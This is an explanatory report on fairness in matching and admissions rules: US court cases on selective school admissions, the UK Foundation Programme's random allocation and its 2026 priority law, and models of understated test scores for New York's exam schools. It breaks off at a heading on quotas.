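Xinis gave the comparison with scores little weight. She noted that the state test was not the one the county used for admissions, which is a fair point. She also said that chance was as likely an explanation for the gap as local norming, because a lottery made the final selection. That is wrong. If 35% of the children in the lotteries had been Asian American, they would have received 48 or fewer of 200 offers less than once in 1,000 draws. Their share of the lotteries was therefore almost certainly lower, whether because of local norming, the grade requirements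 or the different test. (She also misread the figures as saying that 35% of Asian American pupils had reached the top level and 24% of them had won places.)

The county could isolate the effect of local norming, the disputed part of the rule, by rerunning the lottery for the same children with one district-wide threshold. It could set the threshold so that the same number of children qualified, then calculate how many places each group should expect. Economists did much the same with the real preference lists in Boston and New Orleans. The comparison would avoid treating the old system as ideal or depending on who counts as an applicant, though it would not show whether a single threshold is fairer.

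### Fairfax County and Boston

The comparison with applicants came from a dispute over Thomas Jefferson High School for Science and Technology, a selective public school in Fairfax County. In 2022 a trial judge compared admissions before and after the school board changed its criteria, and ruled for a group of parents. He found that the board had wanted to change the school's racial makeup to the detriment of Asian Americans. A divided Fourth Circuit reversed the ruling in 2023. The majority noted that Asian Americans were the only group whose share of offers was notably above its share of applicants.

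Judge Heytens had argued for this comparison at an earlier stage, saying that a before-and-after test makes past results a minimum and would make it very hard to replace an existing policy that was unintentionally harming some group. Judge Rushing, who dissented in 2023, objected that the majority's approach would let a government pass a law for openly racial reasons, as long as the law left the targeted group doing no worse than the others.

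Suppose the school board in the invented example had sent emails saying that it wanted fewer children from group A because of their race. A court that first required the group's share of places to fall below 40% would never consider those emails, which seems a serious fault in the rule. The floor that worried Heytens is less of a problem than it first appears, because a fall in one group's share would not defeat a reform unless the challengers also proved intent. But if judges infer intent whenever a board tries to raise under-represented groups' share of a fixed number of places, as Xinis did in 2021, the requirement to show impact may be the board's main protection.

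The evidence of intent was stronger in Boston, which changed the admission criteria for its three selective "exam schools". The chair of the school committee had mocked Asian names at a public hearing. The trial judge found that three of the seven members harboured some form of racial animus, and that the committee had chosen the plan because of its effect on racial demographics. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court for Massachusetts, still rejected the challenge in 2023, because the parents had not shown a large enough impact on the groups as a whole.

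The Supreme Court declined to hear either case in 2024. Justices Alito and Thomas dissented each time. Alito wrote that the Fairfax ruling let officials discriminate "with impunity" against any group that continued to do better than others. According to Jenner & Block's *The Supreme Court Denies Certiorari in Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County*, he treated impact as one of several factors that help a court judge intent. In the Boston case, Justice Gorsuch shared the dissenters' concerns and urged lower courts to consider them, though he did not dissent.

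Two other appeals courts have since taken a different approach. In a 2024 case about New York's exam schools, the Second Circuit held that a policy that shuts out some individuals because of their race can be unlawful even if their group does well overall. In a 2026 ruling on Philadelphia's selective schools, the Third Circuit accepted several kinds of proof, including year-to-year changes in offers and changes in who qualified. It still required an impact that was "real and identifiable", according to the law firm Rieders Travis, which quotes the ruling.

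The Montgomery County Board of Education says these courts don't disagree, because all of them require both intent and impact. It also reads the Fairfax ruling as holding only that a one-year fall in a group's share is not enough by itself. The courts do all require both intent and impact, but they differ on what can prove impact, and the Boston and Montgomery parents lost on that question.

Even the choice of group total is disputed. In March 2026 a trial judge hearing a challenge to a later Boston plan read the First Circuit's decision as requiring a group to fall below its share of the city's school-age population, which is not the same as its share of applicants. Students Who Oppose Racial Discrimination's *Amicus Brief* (2026), which supports the Montgomery parents, argues that the test has no stable baseline. The Montgomery figures support this argument. Asian American organisations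 have taken both sides in the Montgomery case.

### The question before the Supreme Court

The parents asked the Supreme Court whether challengers must show disparate impact before a court may consider evidence of intent. The Court took the case on 19 October 2026 but replaced their question with a narrower one, according to the docket for *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education* (2026). It will decide whether challengers to a neutral admissions policy must show an aggregate disparate impact relative to the affected group's share of the applicant pool. The justices could therefore reject the comparison with the applicant pool and still require some other proof of harm.

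By late November the only development was a new timetable, with the parents' main brief due on 10 December and the county's on 19 January 2027. KSL's *US Supreme Court to hear Maryland case involving race in school admissions* reports that a ruling should come by the end of June.

A decision for the parents could revive their lawsuit, as ABC News' *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026) notes, but would not strike down the lottery, which the county still uses. The parents would still have to persuade the lower courts that the county had a racial motive for the lottery itself. Another 2026 Supreme Court decision, *Mullin v. Doe*, may make that harder. The case concerned the government's decision to end protected immigration status for Haitians. The Court held that the challengers were unlikely to prove a racial motive, despite officials' disparaging remarks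 about Haiti, because the government had a strong race-neutral explanation. Montgomery County will offer the pandemic as its own race-neutral explanation, and the parents have no comparable remarks from the officials who designed the lottery.

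## Training posts for doctors in the United Kingdom

In 2024 the UK Foundation Programme, which places newly qualified doctors in training posts, stopped ranking applicants by their scores and began ranking them at random, partly because students from ethnic minorities had scored lower on a test it used. But in March 2026 Parliament gave graduates of UK medical schools priority for training posts over most doctors who trained abroad, even though the government expected this to affect ethnic groups unequally.

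### Random ranks instead of scores

The Foundation Programme lasts two years, and UK graduates must complete the first year before they can register fully and work unsupervised. Applicants rank 18 foundation schools, each covering a large area of the country.

Until 2023 an applicant's rank depended on their academic record and a Situational Judgement Test, which asked how they would handle problems at work. *Applying to UKFP 2019*, a presentation by the UK Foundation Programme Office, describes how a computer took applicants in order of score and gave each one their highest-ranked school that still had a place. Every eligible applicant eventually got a post, so the scores affected where people trained but not whether they could.

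*Time for preference-informed foundation allocation?* (2022) reports that UK students from ethnic minorities consistently scored significantly lower on the judgement test from 2013 to 2020. This put them at a disadvantage when applying to popular regions, though a gap in scores doesn't prove that a test is biased. The article argues that neither the test nor the academic measure was fit for ranking new doctors, and that ranking made students compete when the health service needs them to work in teams.

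A consultation in 2023 drew more than 14,500 responses, and 66% favoured replacing the scores. The new method is called Preference Informed Allocation. UKFPO's *Allocation to a Foundation School* sets out how it works:

1. Applicants submit their lists. The computer then gives each of them a random rank, which they can't see during the process.
2. In the first pass, the computer goes through the applicants in rank order and looks only at their first choices. Anyone whose first choice still has a place gets it, and the computer skips everyone else.
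3. In the second pass, it goes through the unplaced applicants in the same order and gives each one the highest school on their list that still has a place.
4. Two more rounds of the same procedure, with the same ranks, assign jobs within each school.

Random ranks give applicants with identical preference lists the same chances, whatever their ethnic group. Allocating posts in two passes is a separate change, and it can give applicants a reason to misstate their preferences.

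### Is an honest list safe?

In this invented example, 300 applicants compete for three schools, City, Coast and Hills, with 100 places each. Of these applicants, 150 rank City first, Coast second and Hills last. Another 90 rank Coast first, and 60 rank Hills first.

In the first pass, City takes the 100 best-ranked of its 150 applicants, Coast takes all 90 of its applicants, and Hills takes all 60. Coast has only 10 places left for the 50 people City turned down, so the other 40 go to Hills.

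Now suppose one person who prefers City lists Coast first. The table compares this with an honest list, under the two-pass procedure and under the old single pass with random ranks in place of scores.

| Procedure and list | Chance of City | Chance of Coast | Chance of Hills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two passes, honest list | 67% | 7% | 27% |
| Two passes, Coast first | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| One pass, honest list | 67% | 17% | 17% |
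| One pass, Coast first | 0% | 83% | 17% |

With one pass, the false list only swaps the chance of City for a better chance of Coast, so there is no reason to submit it. With two passes, it also removes a 27% risk of Hills. Someone who values City at 100, Coast at 80 and Hills at 0 can expect 72 from an honest list and 80 from the false one, so an honest list is not always the best choice. The first pass works like immediate acceptance, the rule that Boston abandoned because it rewarded this kind of gaming.

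Peter Prinsley, a surgeon and Labour MP, made this complaint in an April 2026 debate (Parallel Parliament, *Junior Doctors’ Foundation Programme*, 2026). He said students list schools "they think they can realistically get" and blamed the random ranks, but the cause is the separate first pass. UKFPO could drop that pass and keep the lottery.

Fewer people would then get the school they listed first. In the example, the share falls from 83% with two passes to about 78% with one, because some people who listed Coast first lose it to better-ranked applicants who had wanted City. This is a reasonable argument for two passes, but two passes favour applicants who are able to take risks. Someone with a sick parent near Coast may not dare to list City. UKFPO does let applicants with certain personal circumstances apply for a place in a particular area before the main allocation, which should protect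 some of them.

Prinsley also criticised the treatment of couples. Two applicants who link their applications both receive the worse of their two ranks. In the example, each applicant applying alone has a 67% chance of getting City, but a linked pair has only about a 44% chance, because both ranks must be good enough. Their chance of both getting City would be the same if they applied separately. Linking gives them a good chance of staying together elsewhere, but removes the chance that only one of them gets City. If no school has two places left when their turn comes, the computer breaks the link and starts the allocation again.

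### First choices before and after the change

UKFPO's *Comparison of Foundation Programme allocation results* (2026) gives the following shares of applicants who got one of their top choices.

| | 2017–2022 (scores) | 2023 (scores) | 2024 (random) | 2025 (random) | 2026 (random) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | 74–78% | 71% | 75% | 84% | 82% |
| One of top two | 82–86% | 86% | 83% | 89% | 88% |
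| One of top five | 94–96% | 95% | 92% | 95% | 95% |

Stephen Kinnock, a health minister, defended the new system in the April debate by comparing the 82% of applicants who got their first choice in 2026 with the 71% who did in 2023. But 2023 was the worst of the seven years under the old system, which averaged about 75%, the same as the first year of random ranks. The 2026 figure also leaves out 738 applicants whom UKFPO had put on a reserve list that March. With them included, about 77% had their first choice at that point.

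The rise to 84% in 2025 came without any change to the procedure, so either applicants' lists or the supply of places must have changed. Applicants may have learned to list safer schools, or the places may have matched demand better. A survey after the results came out, asking applicants for their true order of preference, could help separate the two explanations.

### The loss of reward for merit

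The main complaint about random ranks is that working hard at medical school no longer helps a student get the post they want. Prinsley told MPs about a former intern who came top of his year across Cambridge University. The programme offered him a post in Northern Ireland, and he gave up medicine for consulting.

*UK foundation doctors' perceptions of preference informed allocation* reports a national survey of doctors in their first foundation year. Most respondents disagreed that the new method was equitable, but most were glad they hadn't had to take the judgement test. UK-trained, white and younger doctors were more critical of the method than overseas-trained, minority-ethnic and older ones. Only 13.8% of those invited replied, but 75.2% of respondents had got their first choice, almost exactly the figure for all applicants in 2024. The survey therefore doesn't seem to have attracted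 mainly people who were angry about their own result.

The case for rewarding merit is weaker here than it would be if a low score shut people out of medicine. Every applicant needs a foundation post, and patients in unpopular regions need good doctors too. Caroline Johnson, a Conservative MP and paediatrician who wants merit back, acknowledged that competition can leave some areas with the people who failed to get the jobs they wanted. A lottery avoids this. Ranking also requires a fair way to compare merit across medical schools, which the government says is difficult because medical degrees are ungraded. Still, a student who has worked for years may reasonably resent having no influence over where they live.

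The government has promised a review of the system. It has also placed some students from three medical schools in local posts over the past two years, and in April it announced plans to extend this to trainees from disadvantaged backgrounds across the country. UKFPO will use the same two-pass method for 2027.

### Who has priority under the 2026 Act

The *Medical Training (Prioritisation) Act 2026* covers the Foundation Programme and nearly all specialty training, which prepares doctors to become GPs, surgeons and other specialists. Organisers must offer places to everyone eligible in the priority group before offering any to other applicants. The priority group is wider for specialty training than for the Foundation Programme.

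| Applicant | Priority for the Foundation Programme | Priority for specialty training |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate of a UK medical school who trained mainly in the British Islands | Yes | Yes |
| Graduate of an Irish medical school who trained mainly in Ireland | Yes | Yes |
| Graduate of a medical school in Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway or Switzerland | Yes | Yes |
| Doctor trained elsewhere who has completed the Foundation Programme | Does not apply | Yes |
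| British citizen trained elsewhere | No | Yes |
| Foreign doctor trained elsewhere, with a permanent right to stay in the UK | No | Yes |
| Foreign doctor trained elsewhere, on a work visa and with no UK training programme | No | No |

For specialty training, interviews and other assessments still determine each applicant's rank, but any acceptable candidate with priority gets an offer before the best candidate without it. This rule is much stricter than the weighting in the US visa lottery.

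### The case for priority

*Medical Training (Prioritisation) Bill* (2026), an impact statement from the Department of Health and Social Care, attributes growing competition to a relaxation of visa rules in 2020. It gives these figures for the two main rounds of specialty recruitment.

| | 2021 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK-trained applicants | 12,799 | 15,723 | +23% |
| Overseas-trained applicants | 9,456 | 25,257 | +167% |
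| Posts | 11,579 | 12,833 | +11% |

The department argues that taxpayers spend more than £4 billion a year on training doctors and lose some of that investment if UK graduates can't progress. It says that UK-trained doctors are more familiar with British patients and medical practice, and that recruiting from countries with few doctors raises ethical concerns.

Its evidence that UK graduates stay longer is mixed. Of the doctors who completed specialty training in 2018, 3.9% of those trained in the UK and 8.8% of those trained abroad no longer held a UK licence four years later. This supports the claim, although more than nine in ten of the overseas-trained doctors kept their licence. However, in three of the seven year groups checked five years after finishing the Foundation Programme, overseas-trained doctors were less likely than UK-trained doctors to have given up their licence.

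For the Foundation Programme, a better argument than retention is that a UK graduate who can't get a first-year post can't register fully as a doctor, while overseas graduates have other routes to registration. According to NHS England, the number of eligible foundation applicants grew from 8,137 in 2019 to 11,205 in 2025. The programme still found a post for everyone, but some applicants learned which hospital they would work in only shortly before they started.

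The British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' union, supported the Act but warned that it was only part of the solution to the shortage of jobs (Tonkin, 2026, *Priority access for UK medical graduates comes into force*). In 2025, UK-trained applicants for specialty training outnumbered posts by 2,890, so some would have missed out even if nobody from abroad had applied.

### The first results

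All 10,810 applicants placed in the main foundation allocation in March 2026 had priority, according to UKFPO's *2026 Foundation Programme Allocation* (2026). The 738 applicants without priority went on the reserve list. UKFPO's *UKFP 2026 Reserve Allocation Update* (2026) shows that 476 of them later got a place and 188 were still waiting when allocations ended in August. In 2025, every eligible applicant got a place.

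The effect on specialty training was larger. NHS England's *Impact of Medical Training Prioritisation Act on specialty training recruitment* (2026) reports that doctors with priority filled 98% of posts in the first round, up from 72% in 2025. Doctors without priority accepted 163 posts, down from 2,168, and all 163 were in specialties or places that no priority candidate wanted. *Sharp decrease in international doctor training places after UK prioritisation* (Pye, 2026) reports that the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, concluded that the law had "largely achieved" its aim.

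Most of the change seems to have been in general practice. Pulse (2026) reported that doctors in the priority group took 2,646 of 4,242 GP places in the first round of 2025, leaving about 1,600 for everyone else. In 2026 the priority group took every GP place. This suggests that overseas doctors had mostly been competing for GP places that others wanted, although the larger number of UK applicants may also have contributed.

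NHS England's claim that competition halved, from four applications per post to two, is less informative. The lower figure leaves out acceptable applications from doctors without priority. Both figures also count applications rather than doctors, and one doctor can submit five.

The department had predicted from its modelling that some ethnic, national and religious groups would lose places in specialty training because more of their members trained abroad. This is a disparate impact, but the priority group also includes many non-white doctors, as those who trained in the UK make up 37% of resident doctors (doctors below consultant level). Whether the impact is unfair depends on how good the reasons for favouring UK training are, and on whether the rule prioritises the people those reasons apply to.

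### Overseas doctors already in the health service

The government said it wanted to favour overseas-trained doctors with significant experience in the National Health Service (NHS) over those who had never worked in the UK. It couldn't assess everyone's experience during the 2026 round, so it used immigration status as a substitute. As a result, a British citizen who trained abroad and has never worked for the NHS has priority, while a foreign doctor who has spent three years working in a British hospital on a work visa may not.

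Some doctors' leaders have criticised the law for unfairly excluding overseas graduates. Mumtaz Patel, president of the Royal College of Physicians, welcomed the Act but asked the government to define "significant NHS experience" in time for 2027. The government has not adopted a test of such experience. NHS England's *Prioritisation for specialty recruitment* (2026) explains that regulations laid in September 2026 keep the same immigration categories. These categories, a temporary substitute for a test of experience, have therefore lasted into a second year, although they fit the government's stated aim badly.

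The 2027 round will also be harder for doctors without priority, because most specialties must now offer interviews to the priority group first. In 2026 a doctor without priority could still attend an interview and might get any post left unfilled by the priority group. From 2027 some may not be interviewed at all, and an applicant rejected at shortlisting can't return even if their immigration status later changes. General practice and core psychiatry don't hold interviews, so priority there still applies only to offers.

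Critics also objected to the timing, because doctors had applied for 2026 posts before the law changed. Parallel Parliament's *Medical Training (Prioritisation) Bill* (2026) records an amendment from the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Mohammed of Tinsley that would have delayed specialty priority until 2027, but the Act kept the earlier date. A delay would have been fairer to people who had already applied, but based on the first-round figures, doctors with priority might have received about 2,000 fewer posts.

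### British students trained abroad

British citizenship gives applicants priority for specialty training but not for the Foundation Programme. This affects Britons who study at foreign medical schools or earn UK degrees at overseas campuses. A written ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Doctors* lists three overseas courses, run by British universities in Malta, Malaysia and Cyprus, whose applicants were left out of the main 2026 allocation.

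The distinction makes some sense if the aim is to favour people who trained in British hospitals, because citizenship doesn't show where someone trained. It is harder to defend for students already partway through a UK degree when the rule changed. Johnson asked the government to give priority at least to those who had started before then. According to Times Higher Education's *British medical students abroad launch legal case over NHS places* (2026), British students abroad began a legal case in July 2026, and their lawyers claim the change breaches the students' human rights. Exempting students who had already enrolled would address the complaint about timing without weakening the rule for later applicants.

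## New York's exam schools: the same rule applied to unequal scores

Eight public high schools in New York City still fill their places in order of applicants' scores, as the UK Foundation Programme did until 2023. Pupils with the same score and the same list of school choices are treated the same, yet Black pupils received only 3.5% of the offers in 2026. Researchers have modelled what such a rule does when scores understate one group's ability. Their models show who loses places and who should get extra help, but they assume that the scores understate ability and do not prove it.

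### One score and one list

The eight schools, which include Stuyvesant and the Bronx High School of Science, admit pupils on the Specialized High Schools Admissions Test (SHSAT) alone. The city's Independent Budget Office says that state law requires this at three of them and that the city chose it for the other five. Pupils rank the schools when they register for the test. According to NYC Public Schools' *Specialized High Schools*, the city then starts with the highest scorer and works down, offering each pupil the school they ranked highest among those that still have places. Anyone left when every place is full gets no offer, and there is no waiting list.

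Because all eight schools rank pupils in the same order, only one matching is stable, so it makes no difference which side proposes. No pupil has justified envy or can gain by submitting a false list. The dispute is about whether the scores are fair.

*Supreme Court case could affect admissions reforms for NYC specialized schools* (Sundaram, 2026) gives each group's share of offers in 2026. *Councilmembers make new push to improve diversity at NYC specialized high schools* (Gould, 2026) gives each group's share of enrolment and the figures for Stuyvesant, which had the highest cutoff.

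| Group | Share of the city's public school pupils | Share of offers from the eight schools | Offers from Stuyvesant (777 in all) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 19% | 56.5% | 534 |
| White | 16% | 23.5% | 133 |
| Hispanic | 42% | 6.5% | 21 |
| Black | 19% | 3.5% | 3 |

Low test-taking does not explain why few Black pupils got in. They made up 17.2% of the 26,123 eighth-graders who sat the test, close to their share of the school system, according to The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's *Data Shows Significantly Low Black Student Admissions at Elite New York City* (2026). About 3% of them got an offer, compared with about 15% of all test-takers. For Hispanic pupils, low test-taking and low offer rates both seem to matter. They made up 26.1% of test-takers, well below their share of enrolment, according to Manhattan Institute's *The SHSAT Crisis Starts in Kindergarten*, an opinion piece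 from a conservative think tank.

### A score that understates one group

The simplest model of an unfair score multiplies one group's true scores by a fixed factor. Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and true scores in both are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The test records group A's scores correctly but records everyone in group B at 80% of their true score. A quarter of all applicants get in.

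With a cutoff of c, someone in group B needs a true score of c/0.8, so the cutoff must satisfy

½ × (1 − c) + ½ × (1 − c/0.8) = ¼.

This gives a cutoff of 0.667, which 33.3% of group A clears. Members of group B need a true score of 0.833 to clear it, and 16.7% of them have one. With correct scores, the cutoff would be 0.75 and 25% of each group would get in.

Applicants in group B with true scores between 0.75 and 0.833 lose their places. They are a third of the group B applicants who should have got in, and those with higher scores are still admitted. The average true score of admitted students falls only from 0.875 to 0.861, so a school that looks only at the quality of its own intake has little reason to investigate.

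The gap widens as places become scarcer. If only a tenth of applicants get in, the cutoff rises to 0.8, the highest score the test can record for anyone in group B, so group B gets no places. That result depends on scores being evenly spread, which they aren't in real exams.

### Where the lost places fall in New York

*Reducing the Filtering Effect in Public School Admissions* (Faenza, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) applied a similar model to everyone who took the SHSAT for 2016–17. It used the city's definition of a disadvantaged pupil, which depends mainly on household income and middle school. Disadvantaged pupils scored lower, but dividing their scores by 0.88 or adding 49 points makes the two groups' scores almost coincide. By comparison, the lowest successful score in 2026 was 66 points higher at the hardest school to enter than at the easiest, though scores so many years apart may not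 be exactly comparable.

The data show the shift. The rest of the model rests on assumptions:

- Ability has the same distribution in both groups, and the test understates every disadvantaged pupil by the same factor.
- All pupils rank the schools in the same order.
- Ability follows a Pareto distribution, in which many pupils bunch together lower down and their numbers thin out towards the top.

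The Pareto shape fitted only pupils in contention for a place, so Faenza and colleagues dropped everyone with a corrected score below 475.

A disadvantaged pupil loses one position for every other pupil whose score lies between their recorded score and their true one. Let r be the position a pupil deserves, as a share of the pupils in contention, so that 0.05 means 5th in every hundred. The number of positions lost, also as a share, is

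(1 − p) × r × (1/k − 1) if r is at most k,

(1 − p) × (1 − r) if r is more than k.

Here p, the share of pupils in contention who are disadvantaged, is about 0.32. The fitted value of k, which is a disadvantaged pupil's chance of clearing any given score divided by a non-disadvantaged pupil's chance, is about 0.33. Under a Pareto distribution this ratio is the same at every cutoff, unlike in the evenly spread example. With these values, the formula and its counterpart for other pupils give the following results.

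| Position deserved, in every hundred | Position if disadvantaged | Position if not |
|---|---|---|
| 5th | 12th | 4th |
| 33rd | 79th | 26th |
| 90th | 97th | 71st |

The losses are largest in the middle, for a pupil with a true score of about 539 who scores 475 on the test. Pupils near the top have few others close enough to overtake them, and those near the bottom are already behind most of the others.

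Faenza and colleagues say that "average performers" lose most, by which they mean average among pupils in contention, who are far above the city's average. The finding held when they ran deferred acceptance with pupils' real lists instead of the shared ranking of schools. The shared ranking was fairly close to pupils' real preferences, since 56% of test-takers put Stuyvesant or Brooklyn Tech first.

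### Whom extra help should reach

If the city can afford tutoring for only some disadvantaged pupils, the model suggests tutoring those in the middle. Faenza and colleagues assume that help brings a pupil's score up to its true level. With the New York values and enough money for 17% of the disadvantaged pupils in contention, the total loss is smallest when help goes to those whose true scores would rank them between about 26th and 43rd in every hundred. Helping the top scorers, as scholarships often do, achieves much less because they lose few positions.

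Helping only pupils within a fixed range of scores gives some pupils a reason to do badly. A pupil just above the range gets no help, and pupils just below her who do get help may overtake her. If an earlier test decides who gets help, she would do better to drop a few marks on it. The only fixed rule without this problem helps everyone above some score, which directs the money back to the highest-scoring pupils.

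Faenza and colleagues propose a lottery in which a pupil's chance of help is proportional to how many positions they would otherwise lose. In the model, this removes the incentive to underperform as long as the budget isn't too large. With real preference lists, some pupils could still gain by underperforming, but they would find it hard to know this in advance. The lottery also requires knowing how ability is distributed. Without that knowledge, the only rules certain to avoid rewarding underperformance are those that never give a higher scorer a smaller chance of help.

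New York's Discovery programme already targets pupils near the cutoff. It offers a summer course to disadvantaged pupils who just missed a place, and those who complete it can enrol. *Just 3 Black students admitted to NYC's elite Stuyvesant High School* (Gould, 2026) reports that about 800 pupils were invited in 2026. The largest losses in the model are in roughly the same score range, but Discovery changes admissions after the test, while tutoring would change the scores.

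However, helping poorer pupils may do little for racial balance. Gould (2026) reports in *Boot camp to improve diversity at elite NYC schools also lacks diversity* that, according to education department figures, Discovery itself lacks diversity. The Manhattan Institute says most pupils at the exam schools already come from low-income families. The factor of 0.88 describes an economic gap, so it can't explain the racial figures on its own.

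### When a second institution uses a different score

All eight schools use the same score. In September 2026 two city council members, Nantasha Williams and Lincoln Restler, proposed that the five schools the law doesn't name require a minimum SHSAT score and then consider grades, teacher recommendations, essays and the applicant's background. Adding a second kind of assessment can hurt rather than help a group that does badly on the first.

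*Matchings Under Biased and Correlated Evaluations* (Kumar and Vishnoi, 2025) extends the basic model to two institutions. Suppose groups A and B are as before, but each institution takes an eighth of all applicants, and everyone prefers the first. The first institution ranks applicants by the score that understates group B by 20%. The first two rows below follow from the paper's formulas, and the other two from the same method.

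| What the second institution ranks people by | Group A's success rate | Group B's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The same understated score | 33.3% | 16.7% |
| An unrelated score that understates group B equally | 41.5% | 8.5% |
| An unrelated score that is correct for both groups | 33.3% | 16.7% |
| The true value of the first score | 25% | 25% |

In every row, the first institution takes 22.2% of group A and 2.8% of group B. When the second institution uses the same score, the highest scorers have already gone, so its cutoff drops to 0.667 and more of group B can reach it. When it uses an unrelated score, many of the group A applicants rejected by the first institution score highly, and the cutoff is 0.753. The unrelated score gives group B a second chance, but it also understates their ability and records none of them above 0.8, so this cutoff is hard for them to reach.

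Kumar and Vishnoi prove that group B's success rate relative to group A's never falls as the two institutions' rankings agree more. The proof assumes that the groups are equal, abilities are evenly spread, everyone prefers the same institution and there are places for fewer than half the applicants. It also assumes that the understatement is mild enough for the preferred institution to admit someone from group B. If the understatement is more severe, closer agreement between the rankings can make group B worse off.

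For New York, this suggests that what the schools' criteria measure matters more than whether they use several. Essays and recommendations could make matters worse if they favour well-off pupils as much as the test does. In the example, a completely fair measure does not help if it is unrelated to the ability being tested, while a more accurate measure of that ability removes the whole gap. Real grades fall between the two because they partly measure the same ability as the test. The Supreme Court's decision on Montgomery County would also have to allow the council members' plan.

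### Unequal agreement between fair institutions

Even if every institution's scores are fair, a group whose members get similar rankings everywhere has more people without a place. Castera and colleagues, who proved this, also found that closer agreement between institutions' rankings raises the number of people in every group who get their first choice.

Suppose two colleges each have room for an eighth of applicants. The groups of applicants are equal in size, half of each group prefers each college, and neither college's scores favour a group. The table compares the case where both colleges rank applicants identically with the case where their rankings are unrelated.

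| Agreement between the colleges | Group A gets a place | Group B gets a place | Either group gets its first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete for both groups | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Complete for A, none for B | 17.7% | 32.3% | 17.7% |
| None for either group | 25% | 25% | 13.4% |

In the middle row, each applicant has a 17.7% chance of clearing a given college's cutoff. Members of group A clear both cutoffs or neither, so those who fail at their first choice also fail at the other college, whereas members of group B still have an independent 17.7% chance there.

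Group A's success rate can fall in two ways. If both groups' rankings agree completely at first and only B's become unrelated, A's rate falls from 25% to 17.7%, although nothing about A has changed. If both groups' rankings are unrelated at first and only A's begin to agree, A's rate falls by the same amount, though more of its members get their first choice. Less agreement can also hurt a group even when the two groups remain equal. When neither group's rankings agree, as many people get places as under complete agreement, but only about half as many get their first choice.

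These results apply to a very large market with more applicants than places, where applicants' scores are unrelated to their preferences within each group. They are consistent with Kumar and Vishnoi's model, in which schools agree to the same degree about applicants from both groups, so the loss comes from the understated scores. In New York, the eight schools use a single test and therefore agree completely about every applicant, so unequal agreement can't be a cause of the present gaps among them.

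### An algorithm for understated scores

*Centralized Selection with Preferences in the Presence of Biases* (Celis, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to correct understated scores without knowing by how much they are understated. The method is for systems like New York's, where a central body ranks everyone by one score.

1. The central body divides each institution's places between the groups in proportion to their numbers of applicants.
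2. It ranks the members of each group separately by recorded score.
3. It goes down each group's ranking and gives each person the highest institution on their list that still has a place for their group.

Multiplying every score in a group by the same positive factor, such as 0.8, does not change the group's order. The algorithm therefore compares people only where the scores put them in the right order.

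Fixing only each group's total number of places could still leave the groups unequally divided between the institutions. In the example where everyone prefers the first institution, suppose a quarter of each group must be admitted but recorded scores still decide who goes where. The first institution would take 22.2% of group A and 2.8% of group B, as before, and most of group B's places would be at the second. The algorithm instead admits 12.5% of each group to each institution.

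Celis and colleagues prove that, with enough applicants and places, the two groups succeed at nearly the same rate and get their first choices at nearly the same rate. The total true ability of the people selected is also nearly what it would be with correct scores. The guarantee holds for any distribution of ability and any mix of preferences, provided that both are the same in the two groups and the algorithm knows who belongs to which group.

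In a test using scores from India's 2009 engineering entrance exam, the algorithm gave the disadvantaged group its first choices at no less than 90% of the other group's rate, compared with at most 50% when only the group totals were fixed. The algorithm also did well in simulations where the groups preferred different institutions or where the understatement varied from person to person. But exam records don't include true ability, so such a test can show that first choices become more equal but not that abler people got in. If the assumption of equal ability is wrong, the algorithm is simply a quota at each institution.

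### Preparation or measurement error

Defenders of the SHSAT dispute that assumption. They say the test is an objective measure that predicts success at demanding schools, and that a low score may show a child isn't ready for the work. The Manhattan Institute points to gaps that appear long before the test. In grades 3 to 8, about 80% of Asian pupils are proficient in mathematics, compared with 43% of Black and Hispanic pupils. In seventh grade, 13% of Asian pupils are chronically absent, compared with 36% of Black and 35% of Hispanic pupils.

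The proficiency figures are weaker evidence than they look, because two tests can understate the same group's ability. Attendance avoids this problem because it isn't a test score, and a child who misses weeks of lessons will probably learn less. Preparation seems very likely to explain a large part of the gap.

Faenza and colleagues would not necessarily disagree. By true potential they mean innate ability, so they count poor teaching and a lack of tutoring as causes of the "bias". They say that the causes are unknown and that their analysis depends only on the shift in scores. A test can accurately measure what a 13-year-old knows and still understate what the child could have learned at a better school. If the test measures knowledge wrongly, the city should correct the scores or replace the test. If the gap is in knowledge, correcting the scores would admit pupils who need extra teaching,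 which the city would have to provide before or after admission.

The basic model shows how much it matters for the schools whether they use one cutoff for everyone or take the top quarter of each group.

| Average readiness of those admitted | One cutoff | Top quarter of each group |
|---|---|---|
| The gap is measurement error | 0.861 | 0.875 |
| The gap is a real difference in readiness | 0.800 | 0.788 |

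The wrong choice lowers the schools' average standard by less than 2% either way, so the dispute matters less for that average than the arguments suggest. It matters far more to the pupils who gain or lose a place, and to those who might struggle in a class they aren't ready for.

Scores alone can't show whether the test understates group B's ability or group B's pupils are less prepared, since both produce the same shift. The best evidence would come from comparing the later grades of pupils from both groups who attend the same school and have the same recorded score, say 0.7. If the test understates group B's scores by 20%, group B's pupils have a true score of 0.875 and should get clearly better grades than their classmates from group A. If the gap is in preparation, the two groups should do about equally well at first. A general finding that the SHSAT predicts success would not show which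 explanation is right, because a test can rank pupils well within each group and still understate one group's scores.

This comparison can still mislead, because disadvantage at home continues after admission and could lower later grades enough to hide an unfair test. Luck can also help hide it, because a pupil from a lower-scoring group who reaches a given score is slightly more likely to have scored above their usual level. If group B earned better grades despite both effects, that would be strong evidence of an unfair test. Equal grades would be weaker evidence that the test is fair.

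Offering tutoring by lottery would provide evidence that grades can't. If the tutoring raised both SHSAT scores and later grades, part of the gap would reflect a real difference in preparation that tutoring could reduce. If it raised only SHSAT scores, coaching would give families who can pay for it an advantage on the test unrelated to how well their children do at school.

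## Quotas, reserved places and random selection as remedies

Officials who want an allocation rule to treat a group better can correct the group's scores, but they can also cap the places that go to everyone else, reserve places for the group or for poorer neighbourhoods, or draw lots between equally good assignments. A cap can leave every member of the group worse off. Reserved places avoid most of that harm, though they have greater drawbacks when they target neighbourhoods in order to help a racial group. Drawing lots often doesn't make the overall result worse, and in kidney exchange it can give a one-in-five chance of being picked to patients whom the usual software almost never picks.

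### How a cap on majority pupils can backfire

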